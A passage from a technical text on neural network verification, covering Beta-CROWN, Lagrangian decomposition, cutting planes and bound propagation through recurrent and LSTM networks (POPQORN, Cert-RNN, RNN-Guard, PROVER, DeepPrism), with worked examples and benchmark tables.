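*Beta-CROWN* brings split constraints directly into the backward pass, without a linear program. The derivation uses the same device as the multi-neuron inequalities earlier.

For every split neuron j with pre-activation z_j, let S_j = −1 if the subproblem makes it active and S_j = 1 if it makes it inactive. Both kinds of constraint then read S_j z_j ≤ 0. For any multiplier β_j ≥ 0, the product β_j S_j z_j is zero or negative at every input in the subproblem, so adding it cannot raise the margin there:

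$$\min_{\substack{x\in C\\ S_jz_j\le 0}} m(x)\;\ge\;\min_{\substack{x\in C\\ S_jz_j\le 0}}\Bigl(m(x)+\sum_j\beta_jS_jz_j\Bigr)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in C}\Bigl(m(x)+\sum_j\beta_jS_jz_j\Bigr).$$

The second inequality holds because dropping the constraints enlarges the set over which we minimise. We are left with a minimum over the original region C, which bound propagation can handle.

Next we add the extra terms to the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached ReLU layer i, with outputs y_i and pre-activations z_i, and has produced the lower bound A_i y_i + c_i on the margin plus the multiplier terms from later layers. We replace the output of each unstable neuron by its lower or upper line, as in CROWN. A stable or split neuron has no offset, and its slope is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is inactive.

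Put the slopes in a diagonal matrix D_i and the offsets in a vector d_i. Now add the layer's own multiplier terms, written as β_iᵀS_i z_i, where S_i is the diagonal matrix of the signs S_j, with zeros for neurons we have not split. The new lower bound is

$$(A_iD_i+\beta_i^{\top}S_i)\,z_i+A_id_i+c_i.$$

Since z_i = W_i y_{i−1} + b_i, the coefficients for the layer before are

$$A_{i-1}=(A_iD_i+\beta_i^{\top}S_i)W_i,\qquad c_{i-1}=c_i+A_id_i+(A_iD_i+\beta_i^{\top}S_i)b_i.$$

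Setting every β to zero gives back α-CROWN. With multipliers, each layer needs only one extra addition. At the input, the pass ends with a linear function as before, and for an l_p ball of radius ε around x₀ the bound becomes

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1,\;\beta\ge0}\;\bigl(A_0x_0+c_0-\varepsilon\|A_0\|_q\bigr),$$

where A₀ and c₀ depend on all the slopes and multipliers. Gradient ascent optimises both together and resets any negative β to zero.

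We can follow this in the example's difficult case, where b₁ is active and a₁ keeps its old limits. The constraint is −(2s − 1) ≤ 0, so

$$F\ge 1.5s-0.9-\beta(2s-1)=\beta-0.9+(1.5-2\beta)s.$$

With β = 0, the minimum is −2.4 at s = −1, an input that violates the split by 3. Increasing β penalises that violation and raises the bound to −2.4 + 3β, until at β = 3/4 the terms in s cancel and the bound is −0.15. For larger β, the minimum moves to s = 1 and the bound falls. In the inactive case, the terms in s cancel at a multiplier of 1/4.

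These are also the linear program's values for the two cases. As with α-CROWN, optimal slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the triangle linear program, provided that the program includes the split constraints and uses the same intermediate bounds. The multipliers cannot by themselves make up for loose bounds on a₁, but they can help compute tighter ones. To find the lowest s for which b₁ is active, we minimise s − β(2s − 1) over [−1, 1]. At β = 1/2 the minimum is 0.5, so a₁ is active.

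Multipliers also deal with empty subproblems. Suppose a₁ is inactive and b₁ active, which no input allows. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ for the two constraints,

$$F\ge \beta_2-0.4+(2+\beta_1-2\beta_2)s.$$

If we keep β₁ = 2β₂ − 2, the terms in s cancel and the bound rises without limit as β₂ grows. The verifier discards the subproblem once the bound is positive, so it doesn't need to prove separately that the case is empty. Here β₂ = 1 and β₁ = 0 are enough, since they give a bound of 0.6.

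*Beta-CROWN* reports that its method runs up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs on complete verification benchmarks. Much of the speedup comes from running on a GPU.

### Lagrangian decomposition

De Palma and colleagues solve the triangle relaxation by a different route. Every pre-activation has two roles: it is the output of one linear layer and the input to a ReLU. They give each role its own copy of the variable, z^A and z^B, and replace the requirement that the copies agree with a multiplier ρ:

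$$q(\rho)=\min\Bigl(m+\sum_k\rho_k^{\top}(z_k^B-z_k^A)\Bigr).$$

The copies break the minimisation into pieces that share no variables. The piece next to the input minimises a linear function over C. For each unstable ReLU, the minimum lies at one of the triangle's three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), so the verifier evaluates all three and keeps the smallest value. It then changes ρ in the direction of z^B − z^A, the difference between the copies, and repeats. Every ρ gives a sound bound, and the best ρ gives the linear program's bound.

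In the example, suppose ρ is 1/2 for a₁ and −1/4 for b₁. The input piece is −s/2 + (2s − 1)/4 = −1/4 for every s. The minimum of the piece for a₁ is −1/2, and the minimum for b₁ is 0. These three values and the constant 0.6 sum to −0.15, the root bound. Splitting a neuron changes only the range over which the verifier minimises that neuron's piece. For b₁, this range is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) if the neuron is active, and the segment from (−3, 0) to (0, 0) if it is inactive. The minimum is 0 in both cases, so splitting b₁ leaves the bound at −0.15.

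De Palma and colleagues wrote two solvers. One follows the disagreement directly, and the other, called Proximal, adds a quadratic penalty that makes each step better behaved. They also proved that, for the same multipliers, q(ρ) is at least as tight as the bound from an earlier dual method by Dvijotham and colleagues. Compared with that earlier method, Proximal cut the average time from 639 to 499 seconds on the Wide network, but only from 813 to 809 on Base.

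### Many subproblems at once

These methods mostly use the same matrix operations as running and training neural networks, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once. De Palma and colleagues take the B subproblems with the lowest bounds, choose a split for each, and bound all 2B resulting subproblems together. In their experiments, B ranged from 100 to 1,600, and they ran up to 45,000 bound computations at once when they also refreshed intermediate bounds. Each new subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers, which are usually close to good values because only one neuron has changed.

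To measure the effect of the bounding method, they changed it while keeping BaBSR's other components:

| Bounding method | Base: time, subproblems, timeouts | Wide: time, subproblems, timeouts | Deep: time, subproblems, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, six CPU cores | 1,352 s, 7,014, 25% | 1,237 s, 2,737, 17% | 783 s, 848, 7% |
| Proximal, GPU | 809 s, 166,478, 20% | 499 s, 80,704, 10% | 207 s, 18,140, 3% |
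| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, GPU | 2,418 s, 725,628, 66% | 3,043 s, 736,415, 84% | 2,055 s, 382,353, 53% |

Proximal's bounds were slightly looser than the linear program's, but it examined many more subproblems and finished sooner. The last row shows that speed is not enough, because the verifier using one-off bounds without optimisation examined several hundred thousand subproblems on average and still timed out on most properties. These bounds cannot carry multipliers from parent to child, and they make poorer use of the splits. They also lack optimised slopes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the poorer performance is due to the missing multipliers.

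De Palma and colleagues combined Proximal, FSB and intermediate bounds from the root in a verifier called BaDNB. It averaged 309, 166 and 10.5 seconds on the three networks. On two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, it timed out on 4.9% and 14.3% of properties, compared with 25.6% and 37.5% for a commercial mixed-integer solver. BaDNB examined 2,064 and 17,255 subproblems per property on these networks, while the linear-programming version of BaBSR examined 32 and 310.

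### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that excludes some points the relaxation allows but the network can't produce. Cuts usually involve a variable δ for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. GCP-CROWN, introduced in 2022, extended bound propagation to cuts that mix these variables with neurons' inputs and outputs. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier, as each split does in *Beta-CROWN*, and gradient ascent optimises all the multipliers together. GCP-CROWN is limited on large networks because it takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which often can't produce useful cuts in time for networks of that size.

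*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gets cuts from the search itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved a subproblem in which the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, so every counterexample satisfies

$$\sum_{j\in P}\delta_j-\sum_{j\in N}\delta_j\le |P|-1.$$

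In the proved subproblem, the left side would equal |P|, so the cut excludes that subproblem. The cut also excludes ordinary inputs, but it is sound because the verifier only searches for counterexamples.

A cut from a long list of splits excludes only a small part of the search space. BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits that weren't necessary for the proof. Suppose in our example the verifier splits b₁ first, with old limits for a₁, and then splits a₁ in the branch where b₁ is inactive. The case with both neurons inactive has a bound of 0.6, which gives the cut δ_a + δ_b ≥ 1. The bound is still 0.6 if we remove the constraint on b₁, so the verifier can strengthen the cut to δ_a ≥ 1. This means a₁ is active in every counterexample, including any in the other branch. There F becomes s − 0.4 with s ≥ 0.5, so its lower bound is 0.1 and the branch closes without a split on a₁.

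BICCOS uses influence scores to decide which splits to drop, and searches several trees to find more cuts. The paper reports that it solved benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not scale to. Each cut adds a multiplier and some work to the subproblems that use it, so cuts help only if they close enough branches to save more work than they add.

Planet's stored contradictions, described in the last section, work on the same principle. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such contradictions in later, related verification queries. A combination ruled out in one query may contain a counterexample in another, but reuse is safe if every counterexample to the new query would also be a counterexample to the old one, for instance when the new query checks the same property on a smaller input region.

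### Recognising a search that is failing

The number of open subproblems and the lowest bound among them show whether the search is struggling. Each round removes B subproblems and creates 2B, so the list shrinks only if the verifier closes more than half of the new ones. Some growth at the start is normal, but continued growth while the lowest bound hardly moves is a bad sign. In our example, splitting b₁ with the old limits turns one open subproblem with a bound of −0.15 into two with the same bound.

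The gain per split gives a rough estimate of the search's size. If the lowest bound is −0.15 and each further level of splits raises it by 0.01, the search needs about 15 more levels, and a complete tree of that depth has 32,768 leaves. With a gain of 0.001 per level, it needs about 150 more levels, which is infeasible unless most branches close early.

BaDNB uses a similar calculation to decide when to compute tighter bounds. It keeps a running average of how much the bound improves from parent to child and compares this with the improvement from more solver iterations, adjusted for the extra time. Splits usually improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper, so at some depth spending more time on each bound becomes better. This reduced the average time on the Wide network from 230 to 166 seconds, with smaller gains on the other two networks.

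If the search has stalled, we can take the subproblem with the lowest bound and run the earlier checks for a loose bound, including its split constraints. If neither the multipliers nor the intermediate bounds are the cause, we can try strong branching on this subproblem. If some neuron improves the bound much more than the one we chose by score, the branching rule is the problem. If every neuron gives a small gain, the relaxation may need cuts or multi-neuron inequalities. It is also worth running an attack restricted to the subproblem, because tightening cannot close a subproblem that contains a counterexample.

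## Carrying bounds through time steps and gates

Unrolling turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one, so a verifier can substitute linear bounds backward from the last hidden state to the inputs, as CROWN does. For a plain cell, which contains only weighted sums and an activation function, the feedforward method needs little change. An LSTM cell also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so the verifier needs linear bounds on a function of two variables. Much of the research on verifying recurrent networks has gone into finding good bounds for these products.

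### The backward pass through two time steps

POPQORN, the verifier by Ko and colleagues, handles a plain recurrent network as follows. Let φ be the activation function, and let f be one output of a network that reads two inputs:

$$h_t=\varphi(z_t),\qquad z_t=Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+c,\qquad f=r\,h_2+d.$$

Here r is a row of output weights and d is a constant. Suppose we already have intermediate bounds on every pre-activation, along with a line below φ and a line above it for each neuron. We write each line as λ(z + δ), where λ is the slope and δ is the shift applied to the pre-activation z.

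To bound f from below, we choose each neuron's line by the sign of its weight in r, as in CROWN. Let λ₂ and δ₂ hold the chosen slopes and shifts for step 2, and let Λ₂ = r ⊙ λ₂, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Then

$$f\ge\Lambda_2(z_2+\delta_2)+d=\Lambda_2U\,h_1+\Lambda_2W\,x_2+\Lambda_2(c+\delta_2)+d.$$

This has the same form as the original output, with h₁ in place of h₂ and Λ₂U in place of r. We can therefore repeat the step with Λ₁ = (Λ₂U) ⊙ λ₁, choosing the lines by the signs in Λ₂U:

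$$f\ge\Lambda_1U\,h_0+\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Lambda_t(Wx_t+c+\delta_t)+d.$$

Only the inputs are left. If each x_t may move by up to ε from its clean value x̂_t in the l_p norm, it can lower its own term by at most ε‖Λ_tW‖_q, with the dual norm l_q as before. For a sequence of length T, the bound is

$$f\ge d+\Lambda_1U\,h_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Lambda_t(W\hat x_t+c+\delta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\|\Lambda_tW\|_q.$$

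The last sum has one term for each time step, equal to the most that a perturbation at that step can lower the bound. For an upper bound, we swap the lines and add the last sum instead of subtracting it.

The formula shows where our worked example loses its margin. On the clean input, F is 1.6. The neuron a₂ is stable, so Λ₂ = (1, 0) and the perturbation at step 2 lowers the bound by 1. With CROWN's default slopes, Λ₁ = (−1/2, 0). The perturbation at step 1 then lowers the bound by 0.5, and the shift in the upper line of a₁ lowers it by another 0.5, which gives the same −0.4 as before. With the optimised slope of 1/4 for b₁, Λ₁W is zero, so the bound no longer depends on the input at step 1. The constants at that step now lower the bound by 0.75, and the result is −0.15.

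POPQORN bounds each class score separately and certifies the prediction if the lower bound for the correct class is at least the upper bound for every other class. This is looser than bounding the difference between two scores directly. If two scores rise and fall together as the input changes, their shared movement cancels in the difference, but it still widens the separate bounds and so reduces the margin that can be proved.

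### Lines for tanh and the sigmoid

Plain recurrent networks often use tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. LSTM gates use the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. Since σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, any method of bounding tanh also works for the sigmoid.

For positive z, tanh bends downward. If the range [l, u] lies on that side, the straight line between the curve's two end points (the chord) is a lower bound, and any tangent is an upper bound. For negative z, the reverse holds. If the range includes zero, the chord may cross the curve. One sound bound is then a line from one end point that touches the curve on the other side of zero.

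Some verifiers require the two lines to be parallel, for reasons that will come up with Cert-RNN. Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, give both lines the slope of the chord,

$$k=\frac{\tanh u-\tanh l}{u-l},$$

and move them until they touch the curve. The points of contact are at z = ±artanh√(1 − k), or at the end of the range if the point falls outside it. On [0, 1] the vertical gap between the lines is about 0.08. An earlier method, DeepZ, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which gives a gap of 0.34 on the same range.

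### How looseness grows along the sequence

As with CROWN on any unrolled network, the verifier computes the intermediate bounds from the first time step to the last, and the total work grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. Using 16 GPUs, Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 images on LSTMs with 4 time steps, and about a day with 14 steps. The time grew about sixfold, while quadratic growth would predict about twelvefold, probably because much of POPQORN's running time goes to searching for bounds on the gate products, whose number grows only in proportion to the length.

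A loose bound at an early step makes later bounds looser in two ways. The excess width passes through the weights U into the next pre-activation range, and the wider range then makes the next relaxation looser. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second effect with tanh. When the range doubles from [0, 1] to [0, 2], the gap between parallel bounding lines grows from 0.08 to 0.28.

The error doesn't have to grow. Each Λ_t is Λ_{t+1} multiplied by U and by the slopes of the chosen lines, so if these factors are small enough, the influence of early steps fades. On trained networks, though, the published results mostly point to growth. These are the average radii that Ko and colleagues report for MNIST digits cut into slices, using LSTMs with 32 hidden units and an l_∞ perturbation of every slice:

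| Time steps | Certified by POPQORN | Estimated, no guarantee | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

The estimates come from sampled gradients. With the l₂ norm, cutting the image into more slices caused part of the fall in the radius. That can't happen with the l_∞ norm, because an l_∞ limit on every slice is the same limit on every pixel however the image is cut. Between 4 and 14 steps, the certified radius halves, while the estimate and the attack distance both rise. The ratio of the attack distance to the certified radius therefore grows from 13 to 32. The three networks are different, and the attack may have missed closer failures, but most of the fall in the certified radius is probably due to the verifier.

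### The LSTM cell and its products

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a hidden state h_t and a cell state c_t (no longer a bias). At each step it computes three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a list of candidate values g_t:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f), & i_t&=\sigma(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i),\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o), & g_t&=\tanh(W_gx_t+U_gh_{t-1}+b_g).
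\end{aligned}$$

It then updates both states:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. Each gate does this by multiplication, so every hidden unit has three products per time step. The forget product has the form σ(v)·y, a sigmoid times a state, and the other two have the form σ(v)·tanh(y).

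We can't simply multiply a line for σ(v) by a line for tanh(y), because the result is quadratic and the backward pass needs linear bounds. Instead we look for planes below and above the whole product:

$$Av+By+C\;\le\;\sigma(v)\tanh(y)\;\le\;A'v+B'y+C'$$

for every (v, y) in the box [l_v, u_v] × [l_y, u_y]. Sound planes always exist, since the product has a minimum and a maximum over the box and we can use those constants. That amounts to interval arithmetic and discards the dependence on v and y. Better planes are hard to find because the surface curves up in some directions and down in others.

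Once all the products have planes, the backward pass through a cell first replaces h_t with a plane in the output gate's pre-activation and c_t, then replaces the two products inside c_t with planes in the other pre-activations and c_{t−1}. The pre-activations are linear in x_t and h_{t−1}, so the pass reaches the previous step with coefficients for both h_{t−1} and c_{t−1}. The final bound again has one perturbation term per time step.

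POPQORN finds each plane by running gradient descent on a small constrained optimisation problem. This method is general, but the search must be repeated for every product at every time step, and again for every perturbation size the verifier tries. Ryou and colleagues point out that the search is also not guaranteed to find the best plane.

### Zonotopes

Cert-RNN replaces the search with formulas. It works forward through the network and describes each quantity by a centre and a sum of shared noise terms:

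$$y=\alpha_0+\sum_j\alpha_je_j,\qquad -1\le e_j\le 1.$$

A list of quantities in this form describes a set called a zonotope. The range of y is α₀ ± Σ|α_j|. Two quantities that contain the same e_j remain linked, so some of the dependence that intervals lose survives. Weighted sums are exact in this form. For an activation function, the verifier uses two parallel lines kz + C₁ and kz + C₂. Anything between them equals

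$$kz+\frac{C_1+C_2}{2}+\frac{C_2-C_1}{2}\,e_{\text{new}},$$

which is again a centre plus noise terms. Lines with different slopes would not fit this form.

Du and colleagues give a small example with a single time step, two inputs and two hidden units. The clean input is (1, −1), and each coordinate may move by 1. The pre-activations are −2 + 2e₂ and 3 + e₁ − e₂, with ranges [−4, 0] and [1, 5]. After tanh, the hidden units are

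$$-0.77+0.50e_2+0.27e_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95+0.06e_1-0.06e_2+0.07e_4.$$

The first output equals the first hidden unit and lies between −1.54 and 0. The second output adds 1 to the second hidden unit and lies between 1.76 and 2.14, so the second class always wins. (The printed ranges are −1.27 to 0.27 and 0.99 to 1.37. They leave out the midpoint (C₁ + C₂)/2, and the second one misses even the score on the clean input, which is about 2.0. The conclusion is still right.)

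Cert-RNN bounds these products by either a coarse method or a fine one. The coarse method bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately and then multiplies. If factors x and y have ranges of width w₁ and w₂ with midpoints m₁ and m₂, their product is a linear function plus (x − m₁)(y − m₂), which is at most w₁w₂/4 in absolute value. Each sigmoid-times-tanh product then adds three new noise terms. The fine method bounds the whole product at once, using different formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs of the ranges, and adds only one noise term. On an LSTM with 7 steps, the fine method raised the average certified radius from 0.0031 to 0.0056 and the running time from 21 to 91 minutes.

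Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on 1,000 correctly classified inputs per network. They perturbed one time step at a time and kept the smallest radius for each input. All the networks below have 32 hidden units.

| Network | Accuracy | POPQORN: radius, minutes | Cert-RNN: radius, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST, 2 steps | 96.8% | 0.0084, 0.13 | 0.0157, 0.61 |
| LSTM, MNIST, 1 step | 98.0% | 0.0152, 47 | 0.0187, 2.7 |
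| LSTM, MNIST, 4 steps | 95.0% | 0.0093, 552 | 0.0095, 29 |
| LSTM, MNIST, 7 steps | 96.6% | 0.0054, 1,523 | 0.0056, 91 |
| Plain, film reviews | 76.0% | 0.0091, 1,342 | 0.0207, 40 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 82.0% | over a day for one word | 0.0080, 2,464 |

For LSTMs with several steps, the gain is almost entirely in speed, as the radii differ by only 2 to 4 per cent at 4 and 7 steps. Cert-RNN also loses some of the advantage of zonotopes at the end because, like POPQORN, it compares the range of the correct score with the ranges of the others, which ignores the noise terms that the scores share.

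Du and colleagues conclude from these results that LSTMs with fewer steps (which they call layers) are more robust. Ko and colleagues' attack results suggest another explanation, that the bounds get looser with length. For Cert-RNN's plain networks, the radii don't consistently shrink as the number of steps grows, and are 0.0157, 0.0222, 0.0037 and 0.0270 for 2, 4, 7 and 14 steps.

### Intersecting two zonotopes

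In the small example, the zonotope allows the first hidden unit to go as low as −1.54 because its parallel lines extend past the ends of the tanh curve, which never goes below −1. At the next time step, these impossible values widen the ranges and loosen the next set of lines.

The verifier RNN-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, removes it using InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes. One is built from the parallel lines, as in Cert-RNN, and records how quantities depend on one another. The other is a box that records only each neuron's lowest and highest possible output. The verifier applies weighted sums to both. It computes a range by taking the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. In the example, the first hidden unit's range becomes [−1, 0]. For a gate product, it computes the box from the product's values at the corners of the input ranges.

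Maintaining the box adds little to the running time. Zhang and colleagues ran the certification on whole test sets, with every word embedding perturbed at once. For an LSTM with 32 units on film reviews, plain zonotopes certified 6.80% of the reviews and InterZono 14.81%, both in about 74 seconds. On Yelp reviews, plain zonotopes certified 15.67% in about 910 seconds and InterZono 27.37% in about 1,100. The gain was much smaller for the GRU, a gated cell with fewer parts than an LSTM, where the certified share of film reviews rose from 17.38% to 17.83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's larger number of nonlinear operations, since the box can help at each one. Unlike Cert-RNN, RNN-Guard bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each rival's.

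### Sampling, a linear program and a safety shift

Ryou and colleagues find planes for their verifier PROVER in two steps. To get a lower plane for S(v, y) = σ(v)·tanh(y), they sample points (v_i, y_i) from the box, 100 of them in the experiments, and solve a linear program with only three unknowns:

$$\min_{A,B,C}\sum_i\bigl(S(v_i,y_i)-Av_i-By_i-C\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Av_i+By_i+C\le S(v_i,y_i).$$

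This places the plane as close under the sampled points as possible. Between the samples it may still rise above the surface, so the second step moves it down by the largest violation:

$$C\leftarrow C+\min_{(v,y)\in\text{box}}\bigl(S(v,y)-Av-By-C\bigr).$$

The shift is what makes the plane sound, so the minimum has to be exact. It must lie at a corner of the box, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. On an edge with v fixed, the condition is 1 − tanh²(y) = B/σ(v). On an edge with y fixed, writing s for σ(v), it is s(1 − s) = A/tanh(y). In the interior, the two conditions combine into a fourth-degree equation in s:

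$$s^4-(2+B)s^3+(1+2B)s^2-Bs-A^2=0.$$

PROVER evaluates the gap at all these points and takes the lowest value. The forget product σ(v)·y is easier because its surface is saddle-shaped everywhere, so the minimum can't be in the interior and checking the edges is enough. As the number of samples grows, the planes approach those with the smallest total gap over the box.

### Mixing planes in a single cell

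The plane with the smallest total gap isn't always the best one for the property, just as CROWN's default slope wasn't the best in our worked example. Ryou and colleagues show this with one LSTM cell that reads a single number x between −1.2 and 1.2. The cell has two hidden units and zero initial states. All the gate and candidate pre-activations equal x in the first unit and 0.5x + 1 in the second. The property is h₂ > h₁, where the subscripts now number the units. The true minimum of h₂ − h₁ is about 0.10, at x = 1.2, but PROVER's first lower bound is −0.11.

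To improve the bound, PROVER computes five candidate planes instead of one. It samples one from the whole box and the others from the four triangles that the box's two diagonals produce. It then uses a weighted average of the candidates P_k:

$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\theta_kP_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge0,\qquad \sum_k\theta_k=1.$$

Every product in the network has its own weights for its lower and upper planes. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to raise the final bound on the margin. In the example, the bound rises from −0.11 to 0.01, which proves the property.

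The verifier never considers separate cases, although the paper calls this step splitting. If every candidate plane P_k lies below the surface S over the whole box, so does their average P. A plane that held only on its own triangle could lie above S elsewhere and raise the average above S there. The method's description therefore requires each candidate to hold over the whole box, but the printed linear program lists constraints only at points sampled from the triangle. The safety shift corrects for this because it is taken over the whole box.

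We can check the candidates for h₂ in the example. The five turn out to be only two different planes,

$$P=0.04o+0.46c+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q=0.13o+0.63c-0.17,$$

where o is the output gate's pre-activation and c the cell state. The range of o is [0.4, 1.6]. The paper prints a range of [−0.79, 0.62] for c, on which P would fail, but this must be a slip, since the stated weights give about [0.23, 0.77]. With o and c both positive, the sigmoid and tanh both bend downward. The gap between the surface and a plane is then smallest at a corner, so four points are enough:

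| Corner (o, c) | σ(o)·tanh(c) | P | Q | 0.31P + 0.69Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.23) | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| (0.4, 0.77) | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.367 | 0.371 |
| (1.6, 0.23) | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| (1.6, 0.77) | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.523 | 0.494 |

Both planes, and the mixture that gradient descent chose, are valid lower bounds over the whole box. The mixture helps because it puts most of its weight on Q, the tighter plane where the margin is smallest. At that point, x = 1.2 (the last row of the table), Q is only 0.015 below the surface, while P is 0.11 below.

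True splitting would cut the box into parts and bound the network once for each. Each plane would need to hold only within its part, so it could be much tighter, but the number of subproblems would grow. PROVER keeps a single problem, and its mixture of planes is still one plane that must hold over the whole box. Its bounds therefore can't be tighter than the best possible when each operation is relaxed separately.

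### What PROVER can certify

Ryou and colleagues compared certified radii slice by slice on a seven-slice network. POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image to find the radius for the first slice, while PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with mixtures.

They also perturbed every slice of the MNIST images by up to 0.01 and tried to certify 100 correctly classified images per network. All these LSTMs have 32 units per layer. The "stacked layers" are separate LSTM layers, each reading the hidden states of the one below.

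| Time steps | Stacked layers | Network accuracy | Certified, single planes | Certified, mixtures | Seconds, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 96.1% | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 96.7% | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 95.8% | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 96.5% | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Mixing makes up for the looseness that extra layers add, perhaps because each layer also adds weights to optimise. It helps much less with longer sequences, and even with mixtures, the certified share falls from 91% at 4 steps to 63% at 7.

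PROVER was also the first verifier to certify LSTMs on recorded speech. One network recognises spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy from an average of about 15 frames. At −70 dB, the loudest noise tested, mixtures certified twice as many recordings as single planes did. On another network, which distinguishes 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy, PROVER with mixtures certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Verification is slower here than on the digits because PROVER compares the correct class with each of the others in turn, which takes 34 comparisons per recording. The largest network had four LSTM layers of 256 units and classified motion-sensor data into six activities, but verifying it took less time than verifying the speech networks because it has fewer classes.

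### Truncated prisms

DeepPrism, which Lin and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, changes the rule for choosing a plane. The lower plane, the upper plane and the four sides of the box enclose a solid, a prism with sloping ends. Its volume is the area of the box times the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of that central distance and a measure of tilt, which adds up how far each plane's corners are from the height of its own centre. For one plane over a box of widths w_v and w_y, the tilt is

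$$2\max\bigl(|A|\,w_v,\;|B|\,w_y\bigr).$$

Lin and colleagues gave the central distance a weight of 0.674 and the tilt 0.326, after trying weights in steps of 0.001.

Solving for both planes together, which the paper presents as an improvement on PROVER, gives no better planes than solving for them separately, because nothing in the objective or the constraints links the two. The central distance isn't really new, since PROVER's average gap approaches it as the number of samples grows, as the paper notes. The main difference is the penalty on tilt, which favours flatter planes. Flatter planes pass smaller coefficients back to earlier steps, and this may be why the penalty helps.

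With one plane on each side, the gains on MNIST are large. Lin and colleagues perturbed every pixel by up to 0.012 and tested 100 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each:

| Steps, units, stacked layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 32, 1 | 40%, 5.8 s | 45%, 1.5 s | 83%, 1.8 s |
| 4, 32, 3 | 20%, 17.7 s | 25%, 4.6 s | 59%, 5.3 s |
| 4, 128, 1 | 62%, 22.8 s | 86%, 5.5 s | 93%, 6.2 s |
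| 7, 32, 1 | 7%, 10.9 s | 14%, 2.7 s | 53%, 3.0 s |

On the other tasks, DeepPrism certifies only slightly more inputs than PROVER, in about the same time. It certified 72% of spoken digits at −80 dB, compared with 70% for PROVER, and 46% of spoken words at −100 dB, compared with 44%. On film reviews with embeddings perturbed by 0.05, it certified 84%, compared with 77%.

DeepPrism can also mix several planes, but most of its advantage on MNIST then disappears, since gradient descent can make up for a poor initial choice. Lin and colleagues refer to PROVER for the details of mixing and don't repeat the condition that each plane must hold over the whole box. A reimplementation therefore needs to apply the safety shift over the whole box, not just the sampled part.

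The number of candidate planes can matter more than the rule for choosing them. In the full results of Lin and colleagues, sampling from 16 small rectangles instead of four triangles raised the share of images certified from 45% to 76% on a two-layer LSTM at a perturbation of 0.017, while the average time rose from 20 to 38 seconds. With a single layer, the same change raised the average time from 9 to 25 seconds but left the certified share at 38%. Either the mixtures had already reached the limit for a single plane per product, or the remaining images really can be misclassified. An attack on those images could confirm failures, and if it found none, the next thing to try would be splitting.

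## Splitting inside a recurrent network

PROVER and DeepPrism bound a recurrent network without splitting it into cases. A verifier that splits must choose a time step, a neuron or gate at that step, and, if the activation function is smooth, the value at which to split.

Unrolling copies the weights from step to step, but each copy of a neuron has its own range. Unit 5 at step 3 and unit 5 at step 4 are separate neurons in the verification problem, and fixing one as active leaves the other undecided. A plain network with 64 units and 32 time steps therefore has up to 2,048 neurons to split. An LSTM has more values to split on per unit, because the pre-activations of the three gates and the candidate value, as well as the cell state, all feed nonlinear functions.

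### Which time step

An early split can tighten the range of every neuron at later steps. In the worked example, interval arithmetic gives the pre-activation of a₂ a range of [0.6, 4.6]. Splitting a₁ at step 1 shrinks this range to [1.6, 4.6] in the inactive case, and to [1.6, 3.6] if the verifier also infers that b₁ must then be 0. In a longer sequence, the narrower range would carry into step 3 and every step after it. A split at the last step improves only the relaxation of the neuron it splits and, through the added constraint, the final bound.

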